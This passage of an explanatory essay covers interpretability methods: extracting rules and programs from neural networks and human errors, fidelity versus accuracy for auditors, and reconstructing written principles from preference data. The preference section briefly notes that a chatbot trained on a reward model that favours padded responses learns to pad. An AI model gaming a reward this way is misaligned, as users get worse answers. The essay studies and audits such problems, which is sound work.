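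This control is well chosen, but it can't make up for the answers that BCSS failed to capture. Someone who invents a rule more complicated than the real one may need a longer program than BCSS can produce. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are probably underrepresented. The evidence that people oversimplify therefore applies to about half of their mistakes.

Language models made similar errors. At low reasoning effort, the programs that reproduced the mistakes of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were 29.3% shorter than the control programs. At high effort, they were 18.6% shorter. The model seems to use simpler rules when it reasons less.

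### When several programs give the same answer

BCSS found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer that it captured, and these programs can describe quite different mistakes. In one puzzle, the solver has to expand single cells into three-by-three squares of a new color. Suppose someone does this but leaves the center cell in its original color. They may have thought that only background cells should change color, or they may have drawn the outline of the square and forgotten to fill it in. Programs for these two mistakes produce the same grid.

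LeGris and colleagues measured how often this happens using 148 artificial errors generated by known programs. When they allowed up to three changed lines, BCSS found a program that reproduced the answer in all but one case, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time. When it found a different program, an automatic classifier named the right type of mistake in 57.3% of cases. Real mistakes may be harder to identify, because 124 of the 148 artificial ones required changing only one line.

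An exact match therefore proves only that a rule could have produced the answer; the person may have used a different one. In the librarian's case, two rules could both explain the same refusal. An exact match is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the language model saw the answer before it wrote the program.

The examples in each puzzle provide a further check. If a program represents the rule someone inferred from the examples, it should usually work for at least one of them. Only 22.6% of the captured attempts passed this test, including 1.7% whose programs fit every example but still gave the wrong final answer. The programs for the other 77% got every example wrong, so it's hard to believe that they represent the rules people thought they had found. Those people may have misapplied a good rule or given up and guessed.

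Many of the programs that worked for only some examples worked for the first one or the first few. This fits the idea that people check a rule against the examples in order and stop early. The pattern could also arise because puzzle designers put the simpler examples first, as LeGris and colleagues point out.

More evidence about the same person could separate the candidate programs. In the puzzle with the squares, a new grid could have another colored cell next to the center. Someone who recolors only background cells would leave that cell alone, while someone who draws an outline would paint over it. LeGris and colleagues suggest using response times, eye movements and what people say as they work. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) proposes brain recordings for the same purpose, since two programs that predict the same choices may track different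 intermediate quantities. A recording would help only if researchers knew which signal to look for.

### Small networks and short equations

A model can also be readable without being a program. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used neural networks small enough to understand. A recurrent network updates a set of internal numbers, called units, after every choice and uses them to predict the next one. These networks often had only one to four units. On eight datasets from people and animals, they predicted choices better than handcrafted models with the same number of changing internal variables. In the animal tasks, they also did as well as larger networks.

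A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in a typical handcrafted model. But nobody has to read the weights to understand the network. The state of a one-unit network is a single number, so a graph can show everything the network does in a task with two options. The horizontal axis shows how strongly the animal currently prefers one option, and the vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after a given event. Each event, such as "chose the left option and got nothing", has its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, the preference stays the same.

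In one monkey's graph, a missing reward moved the monkey's preference toward indifference. An ideal reasoner in this task would have treated a missing reward as evidence for the other option. The curves also bent, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was. None of the more than 30 handcrafted models Li and colleagues tried had this feature.

Using a two-unit network, researchers found that the value of an unrewarded option drifted toward the value of the other option, rather than toward zero as they had expected. This rule fits in one sentence, and when they added it to a handcrafted model, the model predicted almost as well as the network.

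Graphs are less useful for more complicated behavior. In the tasks with people, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to graph. Li and colleagues summarized those networks with linear approximations, which are easier to read but leave out any bends in the curves. Small networks also needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject before they beat the handcrafted models. The researchers reduced this number by training a large network on all the subjects and then training a small one to imitate it for each individual, after which 350 choices were enough for one mouse.

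Another approach turns a network into equations. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents a system called SPICE, which trains a recurrent network on people's choices and then looks for short equations that describe how its internal values change. According to the documentation for SPICE (2024), it does this with a method called SINDy. The computer starts with a list of possible terms, finds a coefficient for each and drops the terms that contribute little. Suppose the change in an option's value comes out as

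0.30r − 0.30Q + 0.002Q² − 0.001rQ.

If the last two terms make almost no difference, dropping them leaves 0.30(r − Q), the standard learning rule with α = 0.3. *Computational discovery of human reinforcement learning dynamics from choice behavior*, a forerunner of SPICE, restricted the network's memory to a few variables, so there are fewer equations to find.

In simulations, SPICE recovered the equations of known learning models. In a two-option bandit task, it found new equations that outperformed existing models. The equations for people with depression lacked a nonlinear part that governs how flexibly people explore. A handcrafted model with the same equation for everyone could have expressed this difference only through its parameters. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) also found nonlinear learning through equation discovery, in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear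 reinforcement learning in humans*.

Jagadish and colleagues compare SPICE, which discovers equations, with GeCCo, which uses a language model to write programs. A language model can write almost any program, but it tends to produce ideas that were common in its training data. Equation discovery relies more on the behavioral data, but it can only use terms from a list of candidates.

Short equations can also be hard to understand. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues that a sparse equation, meaning one with few terms, is not interpretable unless the reader knows how to derive it from principles they already accept, though it grants that sparsity makes finding such a derivation more likely. A rule that fails this demanding standard can still help predict behavior or spot errors. A reader can calculate what happens when the value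 of an unrewarded option drifts toward that of the other, but the calculation doesn't explain why a monkey's preferences would change that way.

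## What is lost when rules are extracted from a neural network?

A neural network is easier to study than a librarian because an observer can run it on any case and inspect every number inside it. But those numbers don't form a rule that a person could follow, so researchers have tried since 1988 to extract rules from trained networks. They usually have to choose between short rules that give different answers from the network in some cases and rules that always match it but tend to be too long to read.

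### Watching the answers or opening the network

Suppose the library trains a network on the librarian's record and lets it decide which fees to waive. One way to extract a rule is to submit many requests, record the network's answers and fit a rule to them without looking inside the network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called such methods pedagogical in their 1995 survey. Decompositional methods write a rule for each unit in the network, then combine these rules layer by layer to connect the facts of a request to the decision. Eclectic methods also examine the units, but write rules that go straight from the facts to the decision.

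Even a single unit can require many rules. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so it may switch on whenever at least five of ten conditions hold. Expressing this with rules that join conditions by "and" takes 252 of them, one for each choice of five conditions, and combining several layers can multiply the number further. Craven and Shavlik found in earlier work that methods limited to "and" rules typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) and concluded that most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

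Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if retraining the network and extracting rules again produces rules that classify cases the same way. Consistency depends on the network as well as the method, because if two equally accurate networks disagree on many cases, faithful rules for them must also disagree. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions, although tests with readers show that these counts can be misleading.

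### How TREPAN turns answers into a tree

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, is a pedagogical method. It first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It then grows a decision tree, always working next on the branch where another question could raise fidelity the most. The score for the end of a branch, n, is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

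where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive there and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree and the network agree. A branch that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits that one first.

An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer and fewer examples to learn from as the tree gets deeper. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and using the network to label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. A question can test a single condition or a threshold, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold. Threshold questions avoid long lists of "and" rules. TREPAN stops splitting a branch when there is a high probability that nearly all cases there get the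 same answer. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

TREPAN invents cases by drawing each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data, so it could query the library's network about a borrower who joined this morning and already has nine late books. The tree may then include questions about distinctions that never matter for real borrowers.

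Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The network had to recognize promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognize DNA regions that code for proteins, diagnose heart disease, and identify the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm at the time, to learn trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
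| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Replacing the network with a TREPAN tree reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points. The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. They had about 9 to 12 questions each, while the C4.5 tree for protein coding had 155. But TREPAN's threshold questions each list several conditions, and on promoters its trees mentioned about twice as many conditions as the C4.5 trees. Craven and Shavlik argued from these counts that the two kinds of tree were equally comprehensible, but they did not test this with readers.

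### Why fidelity and accuracy conflict

When a network makes a mistake, a rule extracted from it must either copy the mistake, which lowers the rule's accuracy, or correct it, which lowers the rule's fidelity to the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

Suppose the library's network decides 90% of requests correctly according to the written fee policy. A rule with full fidelity makes the same mistakes, so it also gets 90% right, and a rule that gets 94% right can't have full fidelity. This second rule is wrong on 6% of requests and the network on 10%. Each request has only two possible answers, so the rule and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network makes all of the rule's mistakes, they disagree on the other 4% of requests that the network gets wrong, and fidelity is 96%. If they have no mistakes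 in common, they disagree on 10% + 6% = 16%, and fidelity is 84%.

More generally, if the network is right on a share a of yes-or-no cases and the rule is right on a share b, and both shares are above one half, then

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Zhou noted that many researchers had extracted rules that were more accurate than the network. If they had pushed those rules to full fidelity, accuracy would have fallen to the network's level. Zhou concluded that which criterion to drop depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an accurate and readable system is only using the network as a tool and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand how the network works should ignore the rule's accuracy. A rule more accurate than the network is undesirable for the second purpose, because it can't correctly describe how the network produces its outputs.

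### What an auditor needs

Zhou's reasoning implies that a city auditor checking the library's network should ask for a faithful rule and ignore its accuracy. The example supports this, because the rule that is right on 94% of requests would make the network look better than it is. Even with 96% fidelity, the rule gives the correct answer on 4 of the 10 requests in every hundred that the network gets wrong, so an auditor who read only the rule would miss 40% of the network's mistakes. With 84% fidelity, she would miss all ten and attribute to the network six mistakes that it doesn't make. She still needs the fee policy as a standard, but she has to compare it with the network's decisions instead of the rule's.

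High overall fidelity isn't enough for her either, because most of the agreement comes from cases that both the network and the rule get right. On yes-or-no tasks, the share of cases that both get wrong is

(network's error rate + rule's error rate − rate of disagreement) / 2.

In Craven and Shavlik's tests of TREPAN on the promoters problem, the networks were wrong on an average of 9.4% of cases, the trees were wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75% of cases, so the trees repeated only about 40% of the networks' mistakes.

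| Task | Fidelity | Share of the network's mistakes that the tree repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 83% |

The trees for heart disease and protein coding have similar fidelity, but the protein trees would hide four times as large a share of the network's mistakes. An auditor should therefore ask for fidelity overall, on the network's mistakes, and on any group of people she is worried about.

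Rare mistakes are harder to find, because a test sample may not contain any. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied networks with a restricted design that lets a computer rewrite them as Python code. One of the resulting programs had to output how often each number in a list appears. It got every list in the test sample right, but a tool that searches for counterexamples found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but its possible answers stopped at six because no list in the training data had required a seven.

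A second network of the same design got 42 of the 335,922 possible lists wrong, or about one in 8,000. A random test of 2,000 lists would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks got every list right. An auditor would want both the search that found the mistake and the readable code that explained it.

### Exact rules that are too long to read

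Many networks can be converted into rules that reproduce their outputs exactly. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted total if that total is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Caglar Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) uses this fact to convert such networks into equivalent decision trees. Each split in the tree tests whether a particular unit is on, and each branch ends in a formula for the output.

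For example, suppose a tiny network sets the fee in dollars for a book that is d days late:

fee = max(0, d − 2) − max(0, d − 5).

The first unit is on after day 2 and the second after day 5. The tree therefore has three endings: no fee for the first two days, d − 2 dollars up to day 5, and 3 dollars after that. Here the exact rule is easier to read than the network.

With more units, the number of formulas grows quickly. Each unit in the first layer divides the possible inputs into a region where it is on and a region where it is off. With n units in one layer and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

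C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Ten units with 2 inputs can create 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. With 10 inputs, every combination of on and off is possible, so there can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, each with its own formula. Further layers can divide each of these regions again.

The questions in the tree also become hard to read as the network grows. In the fee example, each question is about a single number. In a larger network, a question might be whether 0.31 times the number of earlier offenses, minus 0.07 times the years of membership, and so on through every input, is more than zero. Someone with a calculator could follow the tree for one borrower but would have trouble stating the library's policy. Removing branches that no recorded case reaches shortens the tree, but the shorter tree may not match the network on a new kind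 of case.

### Networks that work through sequences

A rule for a recurrent network has to include what the network retains from earlier in a sequence. One suitable form is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table showing which state comes next, given the current state and the next item.

In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from recurrent networks with an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm checks whether particular sequences are acceptable, builds an automaton from the results, then checks whether the automaton is correct. Running the network is enough for the first kind of check but not the second. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the automaton with a rough grouping of the network's internal states. Where the two conflicted on a sequence, they ran the network on it. They corrected the automaton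 if it was wrong and refined the grouping if it was too rough.

The extraction process also revealed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on its training and test data, but extraction showed that it also accepted strings such as "25.net", which has no @ sign.

When a network chooses actions, each action affects what happens next. A decision tree that copies 99% of a game-playing network's moves will depart from the network at least once in about 63% of games with 100 moves. The tree may then face situations that the network never reached, so it has no examples of what to do.

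VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama presented in 2018, deals with this by letting the tree play. It asks the network what to do in the situations that the tree reaches, adds the answers to the training data and fits a new tree. It also gives each situation s a weight,

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward that the network can expect from s onward and min Q(s, a) is what it could expect after first taking the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, almost any move is harmless while the ball is flying away, so VIPER makes little effort to match the network there.

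In Zhou's terms, VIPER gives up fidelity where it doesn't affect the score. The trees it produced were simple enough for a computer to check, and Bastani and colleagues proved that one of them never loses a simplified version of Pong. The proof applies only to the tree, so anyone who wanted the guarantee would have to use the tree instead of the network.

MIPS, which Eric Michaud and colleagues presented in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), works from a recurrent network's internal states. In a network that adds binary numbers, for instance, the state has to record whether to carry a 1. If the states fall on a regular grid, MIPS labels the grid points with integers, which turns the network into an automaton. It then looks for a short formula that reproduces the automaton's table and writes the result as Python code. MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The conditions were favorable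 because every task had an exact algorithm to find.

### When extracted rules outperform the network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) used an evolutionary search to extract if-then rules from networks trained on medical data. The search favors rule sets that agree with the network most often. They trained each network on typical patients, defined as the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and held back patients with extreme measurements to test how well the models generalize.

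The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs. Kodavanti and colleagues did not report fidelity, but Zhou's dilemma sets an upper limit on it. The last column gives this limit for patients with extreme measurements.

| Data and share used as typical | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Extreme patients: network | Extreme patients: rules | Highest possible fidelity on extreme patients |
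| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 94.8% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
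| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 99.1% |

The rules beat the network in only one of nine comparisons on typical patients but in seven of nine on extreme ones. This is a good reason to replace the network with the rules, but also a reason not to treat them as an explanation of the network, which is how Kodavanti and colleagues present them. In the first row, the rules disagree with the network on somewhere between 15% and 33% of extreme patients. A hospital that kept using the network and relied on the rules to understand it would be badly misled about extreme patients.

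These rule sets were also long, averaging between 39 and 197 conditions. When the search rewarded brevity as well, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9, and accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

Rewarding brevity also weakened the case for using a network at all. Kodavanti and colleagues compared NeuroRule with EVOTER, which evolves rules in the same way but learns them directly from the original data. The rules extracted from the network were more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons without the reward for brevity, but in only 8 with it. Many of the differences were small, but they provide no evidence that the network helped once brevity was rewarded.

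Extraction is still useful when someone has the network but not its training data. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by extracting rules from the network's outputs for randomly generated patients. These rules were usually less accurate. In the third row, for example, accuracy on typical patients fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. Like TREPAN's invented cases, random patients can have combinations of measurements that no real patient has, and the network's outputs for them may be little better than guesses.

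Researchers can also extract short rules from large collections of decision trees. Liu and colleagues, who reduced the household income model from 32,000 rules to ten, tested their method on 25 other datasets. Ten rules typically explained about 10% less of the variation than the full model. The loss was much smaller in a separate study of 21,023 intensive care admissions, where 1,000 trees explained 32% of the variation in how long patients stayed, ten extracted rules explained 31%, and a single tree explained 21%.

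The ten rules work like a scorecard. One adds 2.35 days for certain patients on mechanical ventilation, and another subtracts 1.82 days if the ventilator's pressure stayed low. Liu and colleagues chose the rules to predict the actual lengths of stay, not to copy the larger model, so the rules and the model could make quite different predictions for the same patient.

### How much of a transformer can rules explain?

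Most of the recent work on rule extraction concerns transformers, the type of network used in language models. Transformers combine information from different parts of a text using attention heads, components that each give more weight to some words than to others.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained on exact tasks and proved that, under one simplifying assumption, a program can reproduce such a network exactly. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. They removed everything that had little effect on the answers, which left three lines that measure how common each character is and output the most common one.

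Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched all of the network's answers on at least 90% of test strings. They succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Even a successful program can therefore differ from the network on up to 10% of test strings.

Extraction failed on all six tasks where the network couldn't handle strings longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on shortcuts that no short program can express. If so, extraction is likely to fail on the networks that most need an audit.

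Even a network designed for extraction can yield an inaccurate program. The networks that Lee and colleagues studied begin training by mixing several options at each choice, and training gradually sharpens these mixtures into the definite choices that code requires. Partway through training, one network got 90.50% of addition problems entirely right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16% right.

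The extracted code can also be readable in some places and obscure in others. In a task that involved ranking numbers by frequency, one program correctly counted four 4s in a list. It then multiplied this count by a learned weight for each possible answer, which changed its second answer from the correct 3 to another 4. A reader can easily check the count, but the weights are just numbers in a table.

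Full-sized language models are much harder to describe with rules, and researchers have mostly described individual parts of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examines features, or recurring patterns of activity, in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. One feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules of this kind could describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers.

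The test was fairly easy, however, because Friedman and colleagues used the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all. The rules were never tested on weak activity. They also found that more than a quarter of features in the first layer depend on something being absent. One feature responds to the end of a web address, but responds much less if "twitter" appears in the text. Someone who looked only at passages that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

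In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict how attention heads distribute their weight over a text. The best programs' patterns overlapped with the real ones by an average of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. Hayes and colleagues then replaced the real patterns in the models with the programs, starting with the closest matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by at least 16% on average.

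Even this overstates how much the programs explain. They predict which words a head uses, but the network still computes what information the head takes from those words. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The replacement test is therefore weak evidence that the programs describe those heads correctly.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem with programs that matched perfectly. It describes replacing parts of a GPT-2-sized model with programs, then training the model further until it behaved exactly as required on a task involving quotation marks. But removing the programs did not change the model's decisions, presumably because other parts of the model had learned to do the same work. An auditor who checked only the model's answers would have wrongly concluded that they depended on the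 programs.

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted entire language models, including attention heads, into logical rules and whole-number votes. They tested the method on classifying the emotion in tweets and compared it with a simple model that ignores word order.

| Language model | Original network | Extracted rules | Simple word model |
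| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| BERT, shortened to six layers | 80.0% | 71.1% | 63.8% |

The rules preserved about 35% of DistilGPT2's lead over the simple model and 45% of BERT's. Their accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than DistilGPT2's and 9 points lower than BERT's, so they must disagree with each network on at least that share of tweets.

Li and colleagues fitted the rules only to training examples that the network had classified correctly, so that the rules wouldn't use capacity on copying its mistakes. Zhou recommends this to someone who wants to use the rules in place of the network. A reader can trace every decision the rules make, as Li and colleagues point out, but an auditor who wants to know why the network misread a tweet would be studying rules that were fitted without examples of its mistakes.

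## Can written principles capture what a set of human preferences contains?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and a large dataset can contain millions of such choices. The dataset records each choice but not the reason for it. The annotator may have picked a response because it was correct, polite or just longer.

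Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices. This is a neural network that gives each response a score r and predicts that people will choose response A over response B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores, so if the reward model gives padded responses higher scores, the chatbot will learn to pad. Such problems are hard to find by inspecting the reward model, because it can have billions of weights and its only output is a score. A score means little by itself, since adding 5 to both responses' scores leaves the probability at 73%.

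A short list of written principles would be much easier to check, provided that it led to the same choices.

### Working backward from choices to principles

In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model judges responses using a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with people's choices and look for the constitution c that solves

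maximize agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Here p₀ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it has c as its instructions. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one pair at a time and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". One of the two standard prompts asks for bad traits, so that the list can include faults that annotators seem to reward.
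2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model goes through the pairs again and decides which response each principle favors, or that the principle doesn't apply.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply (on fewer than 10% of pairs, by default), ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

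The table shows how often a language model judge agreed with the original choices. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo for the invented rules and GPT-4o for AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people.

| Choices to reconstruct | Judge without principles | Judge with principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented rules on neutral matters, such as "prefer cats over dogs" | 37.8% | 86.7% |
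| Invented rules that most people accept, such as "prefer truthful answers" | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same accepted rules, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, all labels flipped | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, all labels flipped, larger run | 33.8% | 61.5% |

The tests with invented rules used only 30 pairs each, and Findeis and colleagues scored the principles on the same pairs they came from. The results therefore show that the method can recover simple rules when the data reflect nothing else. The AlpacaEval tests used separate pairs to find the principles and to score them, with 65 pairs for each step in the smaller run and 324 for each in the larger.

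GPT-4o's judgments already matched most of the AlpacaEval annotators' preferences, so principles had little to add. Including them lowered agreement by four points, perhaps because the judge focused on the short list and overlooked criteria it would normally have applied. Findeis and colleagues made the test harder by flipping the labels, so the correct answer was always the response that people had rejected. In the larger run, the judge agreed with 61% of the flipped labels with principles and 34% without.

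The principles changed the judge's verdicts, but that doesn't show they captured what was in the choices. Reversing every verdict the judge gave without principles would have scored 72.3% in the smaller run, better than the 66.4% it scored with them. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona", so that it picks the worse response even when no principle applies. If so, much of the information about which response is worse came from GPT-4o, not from the list of principles.

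The results also depended on which model used the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with only 39.5% of the flipped labels when it used the constitutions GPT-4o had written for them. The best of these constitutions worked less well for two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, which agreed with 59% and 60% of the labels, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

The method can still reveal problems in a dataset. One principle it found was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". This principle applied to 97% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and matched people's choices on 57% of them. Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotators may not have wanted longer responses, because other principles could fit the same choices equally well. A developer would want to know about the pattern either way, since a reward model could learn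 it.

### One constitution, several verdicts

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule. They divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favors, and an executor turns the principles into a final choice. The executor can be a language model that reads the list, or a simple formula that counts the annotator's votes.

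The following example is invented. The library now has a chatbot, and the librarian chooses between two replies to a borrower who was charged a late fee while in hospital. Reply A apologizes and tells him to ask at the desk. Reply B explains in six sentences which document to bring and when he will get his money back. Her earlier choices have produced two principles:

- Select the response that is brief.
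- Select the response that explains exactly what to do.

Both principles are easy to understand, but the first favors Reply A and the second favors Reply B. Suppose the first has matched her choices 62% of the time and the second 70%. An executor that follows the principle with the best record picks Reply B. A majority vote picks Reply A, because the vote is tied and Clifford and colleagues break ties in favor of the first response. Adding "select the response without unnecessary detail" would give Reply A a two-to-one majority, although this principle hardly differs from the first. A language model could pick either reply, depending on how much weight it gives to brevity when someone has been ill, and the list of principles doesn't establish which executor is right.

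To find out how often this matters, Clifford and colleagues tested six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a set of conversations in which people from many countries discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots. Each constitution had up to 30 principles. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, on pairs not used to build the constitutions. Guessing would reconstruct 50% of choices.

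| Executor | Choices reconstructed: original principles | Choices reconstructed: refined principles | Agreement with the judge: original | Agreement with the judge: refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Best applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
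| Combination of many trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs. The figures in the table imply that only the judge was right on 15.2% of pairs and only the vote was right on 11.4%. Replacing the vote with the judge therefore changed more than a quarter of the verdicts but improved the fit by less than four percentage points. The judge's verdicts depended on something other than a count of the principles, and when they differed from the vote, they were right only 57% of the time.

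Models also disagreed about which response a principle favors. When two models both applied a principle to a pair, they picked the same response 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. A model that judged the same pairs twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even though Clifford and colleagues had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, and the rest comes from interpreting the same words differently.

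### What refinement improved

The refined principles come from a procedure called ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and asks the discoverer to rewrite mediocre ones using examples of where each one succeeded and failed. Many of the original principles were very narrow. With the model DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, a typical principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs, matched the preference in both, and applied to none of the 128 test pairs.

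Refined principles are usually broader, but many contain exceptions that are hard to apply. One favors instructions that are accurate and easy to act on, but puts accuracy first if correctness "is itself the primary focus". The executor has to decide when that is the case, and many readers would struggle to predict its decision, though Clifford and colleagues didn't test this.

Refinement raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73% to 78%. The share of choices the judge reconstructed rose by only one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the majority vote's share rose by nearly four points, almost to the judge's level. This matters for legibility, because a person can easily check a count of 29 votes. The same rule is much harder to read as a decision tree, which Clifford and colleagues proved needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endings to reproduce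 the vote exactly.

As with reward functions, different constitutions can fit the same choices about equally well, so even a majority vote doesn't make one the right explanation of those choices. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices. The first emphasized understanding the user's concerns and paying attention to relationships, while the second emphasized inviting further discussion and giving practical advice, for example about cash flow.

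Principles can therefore be easy to read without making the full decision rule easy to understand. If a language model applies the principles, someone who has read all 30 still has a neural network to understand, and part of the fit comes from that network. Clifford and colleagues don't report how well their judges would have done without principles, so we can't tell how large that part is. In the study by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 72.6% of AlpacaEval choices without any principles. In the newer study, it reconstructed 64.1% with the original principles and 68.0% with the refined ones. The studies used different prompts and test pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it's possible that the principles made the judge worse.

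### Features with explicit weights

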